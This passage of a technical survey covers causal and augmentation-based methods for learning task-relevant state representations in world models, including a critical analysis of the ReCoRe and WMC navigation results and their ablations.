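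- An emission function $q(o \mid s)$ produces an observation $o$, such as an image, from the state.
- Each observation can come from only one state. The observations therefore fall into separate blocks, one for each state.

The environments in a family share states, transitions and rewards, but each has its own emission function, so lighting and camera position can differ between them. Each image must come from only one state. This requirement fails when a target is hidden behind another object, or when the observation is a single frame of a moving robot, which does not show the robot's speed.

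In the basic version, the irrelevant part of the observation is random at every step. Zhang, Lyle and colleagues also consider a relaxed version in which the irrelevant part, such as a background video, follows its own dynamics. These dynamics may differ between environments as long as they do not affect the reward.

### From causes to a state abstraction

A state abstraction groups observations that an agent may treat as the same. It is a model-irrelevance abstraction if the observations in each group are bisimilar, meaning that they have the same rewards and the same probabilities of moving to each group. DBC is based on the same condition.

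Theorem 1 of Zhang, Lyle and colleagues assumes that an observation consists of separate variables, which influence one another only from one time step to the next. It also assumes that each environment corresponds to an intervention on one variable that does not affect the reward, even indirectly. Under these assumptions, an abstraction is a model-irrelevance abstraction in every environment if it keeps exactly the reward's ancestors, meaning all variables that affect the reward directly or through other variables.

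1. The reward depends only on its ancestors.
2. Anything that influences an ancestor is itself an ancestor. The next values of the ancestors therefore depend only on their current values and the action.
3. The environments differ only in the other variables, so both relations are the same everywhere.

The direct causes of the current reward are not enough to predict later rewards. In the CartPole task, the reward depends on the cart's position and the pole's angle, but predicting later rewards also requires their velocities. The linear version of the method therefore runs ICP repeatedly, first on the reward and then on each variable it finds, until it finds no new ones. This is practical only for a small number of variables, because ICP searches over subsets of them, and 20 variables have about a million subsets.

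The theorem shows that a suitable abstraction exists, but finding it requires training environments in which the irrelevant variables vary. Zhang, Lyle and colleagues give a counterexample in which an irrelevant variable has the same value in every training environment. An abstraction that includes this variable passes every test in training but fails when a new environment changes it. The colour of a wall that was always white in training is such a variable, so the causal argument doesn't guarantee that an agent trained in one clean scene will generalise.

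They also bound the error in the estimated value of an action by

$$\frac{J_R + \gamma L J_D}{1 - \gamma},$$

where $J_R$ and $J_D$ are the largest errors in the predicted reward and next latent state, $L$ limits how quickly values change across the latent space, and $\gamma$ is the discount on future rewards. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the denominator multiplies the errors by 100. The largest errors must also cover observations from new environments, so a small training error does not make the bound small.

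### MISA: learning the abstraction from images

Pixels are not causal variables, so the method has to learn the abstraction from images. The nonlinear version of MISA (model-irrelevance state abstraction) does this with four components.

1. One encoder $\phi$, shared by all environments, produces the latent state. A second encoder, separate for each environment, produces a vector for everything else.
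2. A shared network predicts the next latent state from the action. A separate network for each environment predicts the next value of the other vector.
3. A decoder combines both predictions into the next image. The reward predictor receives only the shared latent state.
4. A classifier $C$ tries to tell from the shared latent state which environment the image came from. The shared encoder learns to make the classifier as uncertain as possible.

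The shared encoder minimises

$$J_D + \alpha_R J_R - \alpha_C H\big(C(\phi(o))\big),$$

where $J_D$ is now the squared error of the predicted image, $J_R$ is the squared error of the predicted reward, and $H$ is the entropy of the classifier's output. With two environments, the entropy is highest, at $\ln 2$ or about 0.69, when the classifier gives each a probability of one half.

Like StarWM, MISA keeps a pixel loss but stores irrelevant content outside the latent state. However, its classifier term only discourages the latent state from encoding information that distinguishes the environments. If the backgrounds in both environments came from the same set of videos, they would not help the classifier tell the environments apart, so the term would not push them out of the latent state. The term can also remove relevant information, such as the robot's speed if the robot usually ran faster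 in one environment.

### Tests with two or three training environments

Zhang, Lyle and colleagues first tested the linear version on a system with three variables, the third of which was irrelevant to the task. With data from three environments, the algorithm selected the first two variables. A linear predictor that used only these two had no generalisation error in new environments where the third variable took other values, while the error of a predictor that used all three grew without limit.

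The image experiment used the Cheetah Run task, with two random background colours for training and two others for testing. Over ten runs, MISA predicted better in the new scenes than a version trained on one background or a model that pooled the data from both. It also beat invariant risk minimization (IRM), a related method that looks for features whose best predictor is the same in every environment. IRM's error started much higher and fell slowly, and IRM was hard to tune.

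In an imitation experiment, models learned to copy an expert's actions from two camera angles and were then tested on a third. MISA's error on the third view grew during training, but much more slowly than the other models' errors.

The reinforcement learning experiment closely resembled the toy example. The agent had to swing up a pole using joint measurements and an extra input, which was one of those measurements multiplied by 1 or 2 in the two training environments and by 3 in the test. Small random errors in the joint measurements encouraged the agent to rely on the extra input. The gap between training and test returns was much smaller for MISA than for SAC trained on the pooled data. SAC also failed without the measurement errors, although two environments would then be enough for an exact linear fit. This may be because the agents also received a label for the environment, which allows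 a network to learn a different rule for each one.

These results support the principle in simple cases. The image experiments used plain background colours instead of videos, and measured prediction errors, not returns. The experiment that trained an agent used no images, so none of the tests shows that MISA helps an agent act from images in a new scene.

### Replacing environments with augmentations

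Altering images takes less work than collecting data in many rooms. In the toy example, suppose we train the model only in environment 1 and add random noise with a variance of 10 to the brightness of each training example, leaving the correct answer unchanged. The least-squares weights are then 0.90 for position and 0.01 for brightness, and the average estimate in environment 3 is $0.93x$, compared with $3x$ without the noise. Training in one environment with the right augmentation does about as well as using position alone, but the designer has to know in advance that brightness is irrelevant.

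ReLIC, the method of Mitrovic and colleagues, applies this idea to learning from unlabelled photographs. Under an augmentation $a$, the model assigns a probability $p_a(j \mid o_i)$ to the possibility that image $o_i$ matches candidate $j$. For two augmentations $a$ and $a'$, the loss is in simplified form

$$-\sum_i \ln p_a(i \mid o_i) + \alpha \sum_i \mathrm{KL}\big(p_a(\cdot \mid o_i)\,\|\,p_{a'}(\cdot \mid o_i)\big).$$

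The first term is the usual contrastive loss. The second, the KL term, penalises changes in the whole distribution over candidates from one augmentation to another. Suppose there are three candidates, the first of which is correct, and their probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 under one augmentation and 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 under the other. The contrastive loss is 0.36 in both cases, but the KL term is 0.07 because the augmentation has changed which of the wrong images looks more similar.

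Telling individual images apart is a finer task than telling classes apart, just as recognising breeds is finer than telling cats from dogs. Mitrovic and colleagues prove that if a representation predicts the answers to the finer task equally well under all changes of style, it also does so for every coarser task. However, training covers only the style changes that the augmentations imitate.

Their experiments show the effect of this limit. They trained ReLIC and SimCLR, a contrastive method without the KL penalty, on clean photographs from the ImageNet dataset. On photographs that had been corrupted, for example with noise, the mean corruption error was 76.4 for ReLIC, 87.5 for SimCLR and 76.7 for a network trained with labels. On artistic and other renditions of the same objects, ReLIC misclassified 77.4 per cent and SimCLR 81.7 per cent, but the network trained with labels misclassified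 only 63.9 per cent. The penalty helped in both tests, but labels helped much more with the renditions, which cropping and recolouring do not imitate.

ReLIC also helped an agent play Atari games. The agent exceeded human scores in 51 of 57 games, compared with 49 for SimCLR and 34 for an agent that only received augmented images. These scores are weak evidence of visual generalisation, since the games looked the same in training and testing.

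### The proof that augmentations isolate content

In *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues ask what an encoder learns at the optimum when content may influence style. An image is $o = f(c, u)$, with content $c$ and style $u$, and its augmented copy is $\tilde o = f(c, \tilde u)$. The encoder $g$ produces as many numbers as $c$ has, each between 0 and 1, and minimises

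$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert g(o) - g(\tilde o) \rVert^2 - H\big(g(o)\big).$$

The first term pulls the two embeddings together. The second rewards high entropy, so that the embeddings spread out instead of collapsing. InfoNCE approaches a loss of this kind as the number of negatives grows. According to the theorem, every smooth encoder that minimises the loss captures all the information about the content and none about the style beyond what the content implies.

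1. An encoder that extracts only the content and spreads it evenly over the available range reaches the lowest possible value of both terms.
2. Any other optimal encoder must therefore also give both copies the same embedding and spread its embeddings evenly.
3. If its output depended on style, some augmentation would change the output, which contradicts step 2.
4. An encoder that merged different contents could not spread its output evenly under the theorem's smoothness conditions, so no content is lost.

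The theorem assumes that $f$ is smooth and invertible, so that an image determines its content and style. Augmentations must never change the content, and every style variable must have some chance of changing. The result also requires unlimited data, a perfect optimum and an embedding of the right size, which the designer of a world model does not know. When von Kügelgen and colleagues made the embedding too large in a simulation, the spare capacity stored style, because this raised the entropy. When they made it too small, it lost some content.

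Their simulations also show that probes can mislead, because a probe can recover a nuisance factor from an embedding that stores only content if the two are related. The embedding explained 7 per cent of the variation in style when style was independent of content, but 80 per cent when content influenced style.

### What crops and colour changes remove

Von Kügelgen and colleagues then tested ordinary augmentations on rendered images of seven kinds of object. The table gives a probe's accuracy at identifying the kind of object, where chance is 0.14, and the share of variation explained for the other properties. For the last row, they rendered new images with changed positions instead of altering existing images.

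| Source of the image pairs | Kind of object | Object position | Object colour | Background colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour distortion | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Small crops | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Small crops and colour distortion | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Changed positions in the renderer | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.46 | 0.97 |

An augmentation mainly removes the factors it alters. Colour distortion removed the background colour from the embedding, while small crops left it fully intact. Small crops did remove the object's position, because a crop moves objects within the frame. Mitrovic and colleagues count cropping among the augmentations that preserve content, which is reasonable when the task is to name an animal but not when a robot has to reach an object.

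The results in the table also differ from the theory. None of these augmentations changes the kind of object, so by the theorem the embedding should always record it. But with small crops alone, the probe identified it no better than chance, apparently because the encoder matched images by background colour and learned little else. Adding colour distortion removed this shortcut, and the embedding then recorded the kind of object and much of its position, even though the crops remained. The effect of an augmentation therefore depends on the others used with it.

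Later theory relaxes some of the conditions for separating content from style, using images from several domains instead of augmented pairs. *Content-Style Learning from Unaligned Domains* (2024) does not require knowing the number of content and style variables, but assumes that content and style are statistically independent. *Content-Style Identification via Differential Independence* (2026) drops that assumption but still requires styles to vary enough between domains, much as ICP requires environments to differ.

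### Hidden causes

The environments of a block MDP can also contain hidden confounders, which are unobserved causes of two or more variables. For example, a draught might move a curtain and also push a ball. The curtain's movement then helps to predict the ball's, but not in a room where someone has tied the curtain back.

In *An Analysis of Causal Effect Estimation using Outcome Invariant Data Augmentation*, Akbar, Kilbertus and colleagues (2025) work out when augmentation helps. If an augmentation never changes the true effect of the input on the outcome, the augmented data have the same distribution as data from a real intervention on the input. For a linear model with unlimited data, they prove that such an augmentation never increases the error due to confounding, and reduces it only if it alters the misleading features. In the example, recolouring the images would not help because the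 curtain would still move with the ball. Replacing the background would help, but the model would still have no information about the draught.

They also tested this on a real optical device, in which the image on a screen affected the voltage at a light sensor. A hidden variable controlled two lamps, one shining on the camera that recorded the image and the other on the sensor. Adding random noise to the recorded images brought the estimate of the image's effect on the voltage closer to the true value. A version that imitated the worst case among the possible augmentations brought it closer still.

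### More data does not replace the right augmentation

*Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction* (Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) analyses linear models whose inputs contain useful features and irrelevant noise. A model trained with labels learns to ignore the noise if it has enough examples, whichever augmentation it uses. Even with unlimited data, a model trained without labels learns to do this only if the augmentation varies the noise strongly enough.

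How strong the augmentation must be depends on the loss. Suppose the irrelevant noise has ten times the variance of the weakest useful feature, and the only augmentation adds more noise of the same kind. If the model reconstructs its input, then by Van Assel and colleagues' formulas the added noise must have more than nine times the variance of the original noise. If the model instead matches the embeddings of two augmented copies, any amount above zero is enough. This supports avoiding pixel losses when backgrounds are large and variable. Van Assel and colleagues recommend reconstruction when irrelevant features are weak and the designer has little idea which augmentations to use.

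For world models, these results favour augmentations that imitate the expected changes. ReCoRe combines such augmentations with depth prediction, and CF-JEPA intervenes by masking objects.

### Recovering the whole state

A model can also recover the causes of an image correctly without ignoring any of them. In *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) study a method that pulls the embeddings of related images together and keeps their overall distribution Gaussian. They prove that if the factors behind the images are independent and Gaussian, and all of them change a little between the two related images, the best embedding recovers every factor up to a rotation, including colour and lighting as well as position and speed. Von Kügelgen and colleagues obtain an embedding that keeps content and drops style because they assume that content stays exactly the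 same between the two images while style changes. Whether lighting remains in the embedding therefore depends on the choice of image pairs.

*Back to Parsimonious Latents* (2026) aims to build a selective world model on the output of a frozen vision network. Under its assumptions, one part of the latent state recovers the task-relevant factors up to a linear map and a shift, provided a separate alignment loss is close enough to its minimum.

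Planning also requires the model to learn what actions do. *I Act Therefore I Am* (2026) points out that accurate predictions do not in general guarantee that a model has recovered the causal state, and gives conditions under which accurate action-conditioned predictions do. *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (2026) shows that recovering the state and recovering the effects of actions are separate problems when the data come from an existing policy. For example, if the driver in a set of recordings always brakes at red lights, even a model with a perfect encoder cannot learn from those recordings what would happen if the car accelerated at one.

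## ReCoRe: contrastive learning with depth prediction for navigation

Augmentations train an encoder to ignore certain details but don't specify what it should keep. To address this, researchers at Toshiba's laboratory in Cambridge added a training signal based on depth, the distance from the camera to the surface visible at each pixel. *Contrastive Unsupervised Learning of World Model with Invariant Causal Features* (Poudel, Pandya and Cipolla, 2022) introduced the idea with a world model called WMC. *ReCoRe* (Poudel, Pandya and colleagues, 2023) developed it into a model of the same name, presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2024.

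WMC based its justification on the causal theory behind block MDPs, treating augmentations as interventions and assuming there were no hidden confounders. ReCoRe has the more modest aim of learning invariant features, even if they are not truly causal.

### The navigation task

In the PointGoal task, a simulated TurtleBot (a small wheeled robot) has to reach given coordinates inside a home. At each step it chooses an angle to turn and a distance to move forward. It receives a camera image of 120 by 160 pixels, the goal's location, its own location and its velocity. Because the robot already has the goal's coordinates, it needs the camera mainly to find free space. The colours and patterns of the walls, floors and furniture are therefore nuisance factors in this task, although colour would matter if the robot had to find a red chair.

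The homes come from iGibson 1.0, a simulator with 15 floors and 108 rooms. They are replicas of real homes, with artist-designed textures. Poudel and colleagues trained their agents on twelve floors of five homes and tested them zero-shot on three floors of two other homes. For the test, they also reserved 49 textures from 22 kinds of material such as wood, brick and carpet.

The agents train with many rooms and textures and are then tested on new ones of the same kind, so this is a test with new distractors rather than a clean-training test. The layout and textures change together, so the scores do not show which causes an agent to fail.

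### Two altered views of each image

ReCoRe's contrastive loss works on pairs of altered images.

1. For each camera image, the model makes two randomly altered views. The alterations are small shifts, blur, colour changes, conversion to grey and cutout, which blanks out part of the image.
2. The encoder turns one view into an embedding $q$, called the query.
3. A second encoder, the key encoder, turns the other view into the matching key $k_+$. It also turns views of other images into mismatched keys $k_i$.
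4. The model computes the InfoNCE loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}}$ from the scores $q^\top W k_+$ and $q^\top W k_i$, where $W$ is a learned matrix.
5. The key encoder then moves a small step towards the encoder: $\theta_{\text{key}} \leftarrow 0.999\,\theta_{\text{key}} + 0.001\,\theta_{\text{enc}}$.

At this rate, the key encoder takes about 700 updates to halve a gap between the two networks. The keys therefore change slowly, which stabilises training.

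Both views show the same moment, as in CURL, so the loss, unlike those of TPC and CoRe, does not train the model to predict the future. The loss also leaves some nuisance factors in place. The alterations change the colour of a parquet floor, but the pattern of the boards usually stays visible in both views and helps to match them. Von Kügelgen and colleagues found that augmentations mainly remove the factors they alter, so the embedding may well retain information about patterns.

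For WMC, Poudel and colleagues used only every fifth frame of an episode to make the negatives less alike. Srivastava and colleagues had argued the opposite for CoRe, that similar neighbouring frames make useful hard negatives. Neither Toshiba paper reports the effect of changing this spacing.

### Why depth stays the same

Suppose a wall is 2 metres away and someone repaints it from white to blue. A decoder that reconstructs the image has to produce blue pixels, so the latent state has to record the colour. A decoder that predicts depth has to produce 2 metres in both cases, and knowing the colour does not help. Changing the texture or lighting, blurring the image or converting it to grey also leaves the correct depth unchanged. Poudel and colleagues call this kind of extra prediction target an intervention-invariant auxiliary task.

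ReLIC, the method of Mitrovic and colleagues, instead penalises the model when its predictions differ between augmentations. An encoder could avoid this penalty by discarding the whole image, and only the contrastive part of ReLIC's loss prevents it from doing so. With a depth target, the model must predict the same, correct depth for both versions of the wall, which trains it to keep the geometry and ignore the paint.

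Not every augmentation preserves depth. Enlarging an image makes objects look closer, so Poudel and colleagues left resizing out of WMC. Shifting an image moves every surface to different pixels, and they do not explain whether the depth map moves with it. The shifts are small, with padding of up to 10 pixels. Cutout hides some surfaces, so the model has to predict their depth from the surroundings or from memory.

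Like image reconstruction, the depth loss counts every pixel equally. In a home, the largest surfaces are walls and floors, which a moving robot needs to locate. The same weighting would be less suitable for catching a small ball, which covers few pixels.

The robot needs no depth sensor after training. ReCoRe's encoder receives only the colour image, and the true depth map is used only in the loss, which compares it with the decoder's prediction. The actor takes the latent state as input, so the robot can run without the depth decoder. Training still requires a depth map for each image, either from a simulator or from a robot with a depth sensor.

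### The complete loss

The rest of ReCoRe comes from DreamerV2. The RSSM combines the image embedding with the robot's measurements and the goal's location. With $d_t$ for the depth map, the world model minimises

$$\mathbb{E} \sum_t \Big[ \mathcal{L}_{\text{con}} - \ln p(d_t \mid h_t, z_t) - \ln p(r_t \mid h_t, z_t) + \beta\, \mathrm{KL}_t \Big],$$

where $\beta = 1$ and $\mathrm{KL}_t$ is Dreamer's usual comparison of posterior and prior. The contrastive loss applies to the encoder's output before it enters the RSSM, while depth and reward prediction apply to the latent state. The actor and critic learn from artificial trajectories of 15 steps. Training for 500,000 environment steps took about three days on two graphics cards, twice as long as DreamerV2.

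### Success in unseen homes

The table gives average success rates in per cent over the three test floors and three training runs.

| Agent | 100,000 steps | 500,000 steps | SPL at 500,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV2 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 0.01 |
| Masked World Model | 1.7 | 2.5 | 0.01 |
| DreamerV2 with augmentation | 5.5 | 13.0 | 0.08 |
| CURL | 4.7 | 31.4 | 0.28 |
| RAD | 0.5 | 36.3 | 0.33 |
| DreamerV2 with Grounding DINO | 37.1 | 50.0 | 0.45 |
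| ReCoRe | 36.0 | 59.7 | 0.50 |

RAD is a model-free agent that trains on augmented images without a contrastive loss. The Masked World Model hides parts of each image and learns to fill them in. Grounding DINO is a large vision model trained on images and text. Poudel and colleagues froze its visual encoder and trained DreamerV2's world model and actor on the encoder's output.

Success weighted by path length (SPL) scores a failed trial as 0 and a successful one as the length of the shortest route divided by the length of the route taken. A robot that travels 12.5 metres when 10 would have been enough scores 0.8. Dividing SPL by the success rate gives the average efficiency of the successful trials, which is about 0.84 for ReCoRe, 0.90 for Grounding DINO and 0.91 for RAD. ReCoRe reached more goals but took less direct routes, perhaps because it also reached some of the harder goals.

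ReCoRe's success rate varied widely between floors. It succeeded in 75.3 and 77.3 per cent of trials on two of them but in only 26.5 per cent on the upper floor of a home called Ihlen, where every agent did poorly.

None of the competing agents in this table learned to predict depth, so part of ReCoRe's lead over Grounding DINO may come from the extra information rather than from better use of the images. Poudel and colleagues do not report results for an agent that combines Grounding DINO's features with depth prediction.

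The iGibson tables also don't give success rates in the training homes, so DreamerV2's 1.5 per cent could mean that it learned to navigate in those homes and then failed in new ones, or that it never learned to navigate. Only the first would be a failure of generalisation. The tables don't show how much the three runs differed, either.

### Scanned homes

Poudel and colleagues then tested the agents in five homes from the Gibson dataset, which contains 3D scans of real buildings. A neural network filled in gaps in the scans. The agents had trained only with iGibson's artist-made textures, so the change in appearance was larger than in the first test. After 500,000 training steps, ReCoRe succeeded in 71.9 per cent of trials, compared with 60.3 for Grounding DINO, 36.7 for CURL and 30.2 for RAD.

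ReCoRe's success rate was between 72 and 74 per cent in four of the homes. In the fifth, McDade, it was 67.0 per cent, almost the same as Grounding DINO's 66.2, and Grounding DINO took shorter routes. After 100,000 steps, the two agents' average success rates were almost equal, at 41.6 and 40.8 per cent.

ReCoRe scored higher in the scanned homes than in iGibson. This does not mean that scans are easier to interpret, because the difficult Ihlen floor lowered the iGibson average, which would otherwise be 76.3 per cent. Poudel and colleagues describe the Gibson test as a transfer of perception from simulation to reality. The images come from real buildings, but the robot and its movements were simulated, so the test did not include problems such as motion blur or slipping wheels.

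### What depth, augmentation and contrast contribute

Every part of ReCoRe seems necessary. When Poudel and colleagues removed depth prediction, the success rate after 500,000 steps fell from 59.7 to 0.8 per cent. Reconstructing the colour image instead of depth gave 19.2 per cent. Keeping depth prediction and augmentation but removing the contrastive loss gave 22.1 per cent, and removing augmentation as well gave 5.0 per cent.

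The results for WMC cover more combinations, so the contribution of each part is easier to see. The table gives success rates on the same test floors after 500,000 steps. Texture randomisation is another augmentation, in which the simulator changes the textures.

| Prediction target | Augmentation | Contrastive loss | Texture randomisation | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | no | no | no | 1.4 |
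| Depth | no | no | no | 2.7 |
| Image | yes | no | no | 13.0 |
| Depth | yes | no | no | 33.2 |
| None | yes | yes | no | 0.7 |
| Depth | yes | yes | no | 27.8 |
| Image | yes | yes | apparently yes | 19.1 |
| Depth | yes | yes | yes | 47.2 |

Replacing image reconstruction with depth prediction hardly helped without augmentation, but with augmentation it raised the success rate from 13.0 to 33.2 per cent. One explanation is that a network can learn to infer distance from the textures of the training homes, for example by associating a certain wallpaper with the far end of a certain corridor. Its depth predictions would then be wrong in a new home. Augmentation makes such shortcuts less reliable, and the depth target still gives the network the correct distances when the colours change.

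The evidence for the contrastive loss is much weaker. When Poudel and colleagues added it to depth prediction and augmentation, the average success rate fell from 33.2 to 27.8 per cent. The rate rose on both Ihlen floors, from 38.0 to 45.1 per cent and from 9.0 to 11.5 per cent, but fell from 52.7 to 26.8 per cent in the home called Rs. After 100,000 steps, however, the version with the contrastive loss did better on all three floors and averaged 13.1 per cent, compared with 7.0 per cent without it.

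Poudel and colleagues think the additional loss makes optimisation harder but is still worthwhile, because robots seldom have large amounts of data. That is a reasonable reading of the results at 100,000 steps. The order at 500,000 steps comes from three runs and is decided by one home, so the decline is not good evidence that contrastive learning does harm in longer training, though there is no sign of a benefit either.

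The ablation for ReCoRe favours the contrastive loss much more strongly, with 59.7 per cent for the full model against 22.1 without the loss. However, the 22.1 version appears to have the same design as one that scored 33.2 in 2022. Both are DreamerV2 with depth in place of images, with augmentation but no contrastive loss. Poudel and colleagues don't explain why the later score is lower. If the earlier score is right, the full model's lead shrinks from 38 to 27 points.

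### Texture randomisation

Adding texture randomisation to WMC raised success from 27.8 to 47.2 per cent. Poudel and colleagues call this technique action replay and describe it only briefly, but the name suggests that the simulator repeats the same movements in the same rooms with different textures. This would produce pairs of images with identical geometry and different materials, which is closer to a real style intervention than recolouring a finished image.

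The technique also prepares the agent for exactly the kind of change that occurs in the test. A designer who expects new textures can use it in a simulator, but not in a real home, where nobody can replace the floors between runs. Poudel and colleagues acknowledge this limit and therefore tested WMC without action replay.

It is unclear whether ReCoRe still uses texture randomisation. Poudel and colleagues list only the five image alterations and never mention action replay, but the caption of their diagram describes the data augmentation as "texture variations". If the full model trained with randomised textures and the version without the contrastive loss did not, the difference between 59.7 and 22.1 per cent would reflect both the loss and the randomisation. Neither paper includes an agent with depth prediction, augmentation and texture randomisation but no contrastive loss, which would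 separate the two effects.

Some of ReCoRe's ablation results also appear to predate the model. Without depth, ReCoRe's success rates on the three floors were 0.9, 0.2 and 1.2 per cent after 500,000 steps, the same as for WMC without depth and texture randomisation. The versions with image reconstruction also match, at 28.6, 6.6 and 22.3 per cent. New training runs would be very unlikely to reproduce all six numbers, so Poudel and colleagues probably reused the 2022 results.

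Meanwhile, the full model improved from 47.2 to 59.7 per cent. The ReCoRe paper does not mention WMC or explain this improvement, and the two descriptions of the method are very similar. If the ablations are older, they compare a newer full model with reduced versions of its predecessor, which makes each removed part look more important than it was. The case for depth holds either way, because removing it lowered success from 27.8 to 0.7 per cent within the 2022 results.

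The 2022 table also contains an error. For DreamerV2 with augmentation, it lists 7.2, 1.1 and 9.7 per cent on the three floors, which average 6.0, but a total of 13.0. The later table lists 14.7, 3.9 and 20.5 per cent for the same agent, which do average 13.0, so the 2022 total was probably right and the figures for the individual floors wrong.

### Did the encoder collapse?

Poudel and colleagues argue that the agent fails without depth prediction because the encoder's features collapse. In a model-free agent such as CURL, gradients from the reward-driven part of training reach the encoder. DreamerV2 trains its actor and critic separately, on artificial trajectories, so their gradients do not reach it. Image reconstruction normally compensates for this, and they argue that a contrastive loss without reconstruction gives the encoder too little guidance.

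But InfoNCE itself penalises collapse, because a constant embedding leaves the loss at the level of random guessing. Logging the contrastive loss would therefore show whether the encoder had collapsed, as would measuring the variance of the embeddings or using a simple probe.

Poudel and colleagues report none of these measurements and infer the collapse from the success rate alone. Their only direct evidence of what any version of the model represents is a set of example images, in which the complete ReCoRe predicts similar depths when a room's textures change. A low success rate is weak evidence of collapse, because DreamerV2 succeeded in only 1.5 per cent of trials even though its reconstruction loss also penalises collapse.

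The design of the model suggests another explanation. The contrastive loss trains the encoder's output, but the actor uses the latent state. Without depth prediction, only the reward loss trains the latent state to include information from the image, while the KL term penalises whatever the prior cannot predict. The robot's position and the goal's coordinates may be enough to predict much of the reward, so the latent state could contain almost no information from the image even if the encoder had learned good embeddings.

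This would also explain why other world models work without a decoder. CVRL and R2-Dreamer match the latent state with the image, and CoRe matches the image with a forecast from the recurrent model. In each case the visual loss trains the latent state directly. Moving ReCoRe's contrastive loss from the encoder's output to the latent state would test this explanation, but neither Toshiba paper describes this experiment.

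In their conference slides, Poudel and colleagues explain the two signals differently. They write that contrastive learning captures the global context of an image, while the auxiliary task preserves local detail. An encoder trained only with the contrastive loss might therefore distinguish a kitchen from a hallway without recording where the chairs stand. Its embeddings would not have collapsed, but a robot could not navigate with them. In the abstract of the preprint, Poudel and colleagues write that simply adding a contrastive loss to a world model fails, but in the conference version they write that it "is not good enough". They still describe the failure as collapse in the main text.

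### Denoising and segmentation instead of depth

Depth maps were not available for the DeepMind Control Suite, so Poudel and colleagues tried two other auxiliary tasks. Denoising requires the model to recover the original image from an altered one. Semantic segmentation requires it to label each pixel with the kind of object it belongs to. The table gives the average return over six Control Suite tasks, calculated from the published scores for each.

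| Agent | 100,000 steps | 500,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Dreamer | 290 | 783 |
| CURL | 560 | 846 |
| RAD | 717 | 898 |
| ReCoRe with denoising | 515 | 764 |
| ReCoRe with segmentation | 651 | 833 |

Poudel and colleagues acknowledge that denoising is not a fully invariant task, because the image to be reconstructed still contains the original colours and textures. Predicting a segmentation map, which leaves these out, produced higher average returns. The largest difference was on Reacher, where the return after 100,000 steps was 982 with segmentation and 327 with denoising. A segmentation map can mark the target as a separate object, which would train the latent state to record it. StarWM's masks tended to lose this target, as did contrastive losses that draw negatives only from the same episode.

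ReCoRe with segmentation beat CURL in 8 of 12 comparisons, counting each task once at 100,000 steps and once at 500,000. CURL's average was slightly higher than ReCoRe's after 500,000 steps, mainly because CURL scored 926 on Finger Spin and ReCoRe scored 591. RAD had the highest average at both points. Poudel and colleagues do not treat RAD as a main competitor because it learns features for a single task and not for reuse on later ones, but their experiments do not test such reuse.

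The control tasks looked the same in training and testing and had no added distractors, so these results provide little evidence about invariance. They mainly show that the method can learn without depth maps. The denoising scores are identical to WMC's scores, which Poudel and colleagues said in 2022 came from reconstructing the original image. Both descriptions can be true if the model received altered images, since recovering the original then amounts to denoising.

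### Language instead of contrast

In *LanGWM*, Poudel, Pandya and colleagues (2023) kept depth prediction and augmentation but replaced the contrastive loss with language. During training, the model hides up to three objects in each image and receives a short description of their type, direction and distance. It then predicts the depth of the whole scene, including the hidden parts. The description is empty during testing.

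LanGWM succeeded in 6.8 per cent of trials on the same iGibson floors after 100,000 steps, and in under 2 per cent without the descriptions. WMC had already reached 22.3 per cent after as many steps, and ReCoRe later reached 36.0, although Poudel and colleagues call LanGWM's result state of the art. DreamerV2 with depth prediction and augmentation, which used neither language nor a contrastive loss, had reached 7.0. The encoders differ, so the comparison is imperfect, but it gives no sign that language was a good replacement for the contrastive loss when training data was limited.

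### Depth in later models

Toshiba's *World Models for Embodied Agents*, the laboratory's summary of this research, lists WMC, LanGWM and ReCoRe but no later models. No other group appears to have published a replication of the iGibson results. Several teams have since used depth in related ways, mostly in different kinds of models.

The closest relative comes from the agricultural robot company Aigen. Khan (2026), in *Depth-Regularized JEPA World Models Learn More Transferable Representations*, trained a small world model on about 31,000 video frames from a farm robot. The model is a JEPA (joint-embedding predictive architecture), which predicts the embedding of the next image instead of its pixels. Khan's version does not predict a depth map either. The encoder $f$ processes both the colour image and the matching depth map, and the added loss is

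$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{depth}} = 1 - \cos\big(f(x^{\text{RGB}}),\, \text{sg}[f(x^{\text{depth}})]\big).$$

The cosine is 1 when the two embeddings point in the same direction. The stop-gradient, "sg", makes the loss move the image embedding towards the depth embedding but not the reverse. A separate term prevents collapse by keeping the embeddings spread out in a Gaussian distribution. As with ReCoRe, the robot needs only colour images after training.

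Khan measured the embeddings themselves, which Poudel and colleagues had not done. A linear probe estimated the robot's own movement from them, and its mean squared error fell from 0.0022 to 0.0015 with the new training method. On TartanGround, a simulated dataset with other robots and environments, the similarity between the predicted and actual embeddings at the end of a 20-step forecast rose from 0.458 to 0.537. On the farm robot's own videos, the similarity for 10-step forecasts fell slightly, from 0.903 to 0.890. These figures come from one representative run. The new method also enlarges the predictor during training, so the main comparison does not isolate the effect of depth.

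Aligning embeddings with depth adds geometric information but does not necessarily remove information about appearance, such as lighting. Khan altered some videos, for example with a sudden change in brightness, and measured how far the next embedding was from the model's prediction. The model trained with depth separated altered from normal videos more clearly, including on lighting and shadows. Khan interprets this as better physical understanding, which is reasonable for a model that should notice implausible events. But if the embedding were invariant to brightness, a change in brightness would not have affected it.

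Using depth as an input removes more of the appearance. *Dear LLaVA, Please Drive* (2026) compares two navigation models trained on the same 12 simulated environments, one with depth images and one with colour images. The depth model did better in every test scenario. The colour model often mistook shadows for obstacles and predicted collisions on open ground, and it failed completely in one forest scenario. This supports the idea that geometry carries over to new scenes better than appearance does, but a robot that uses depth as an input needs a depth sensor or a separate depth estimator.

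Such sensors add hardware and are sensitive to interference from the surroundings, according to *What Limits Vision-and-Language Navigation?* (2026). Its navigation model, StereoNav, learns to predict depth alongside its next four actions. Robots using StereoNav follow spoken or written directions instead of coordinates, so they also need to recognise the things mentioned in those directions. Depth therefore could not be the model's only visual target.

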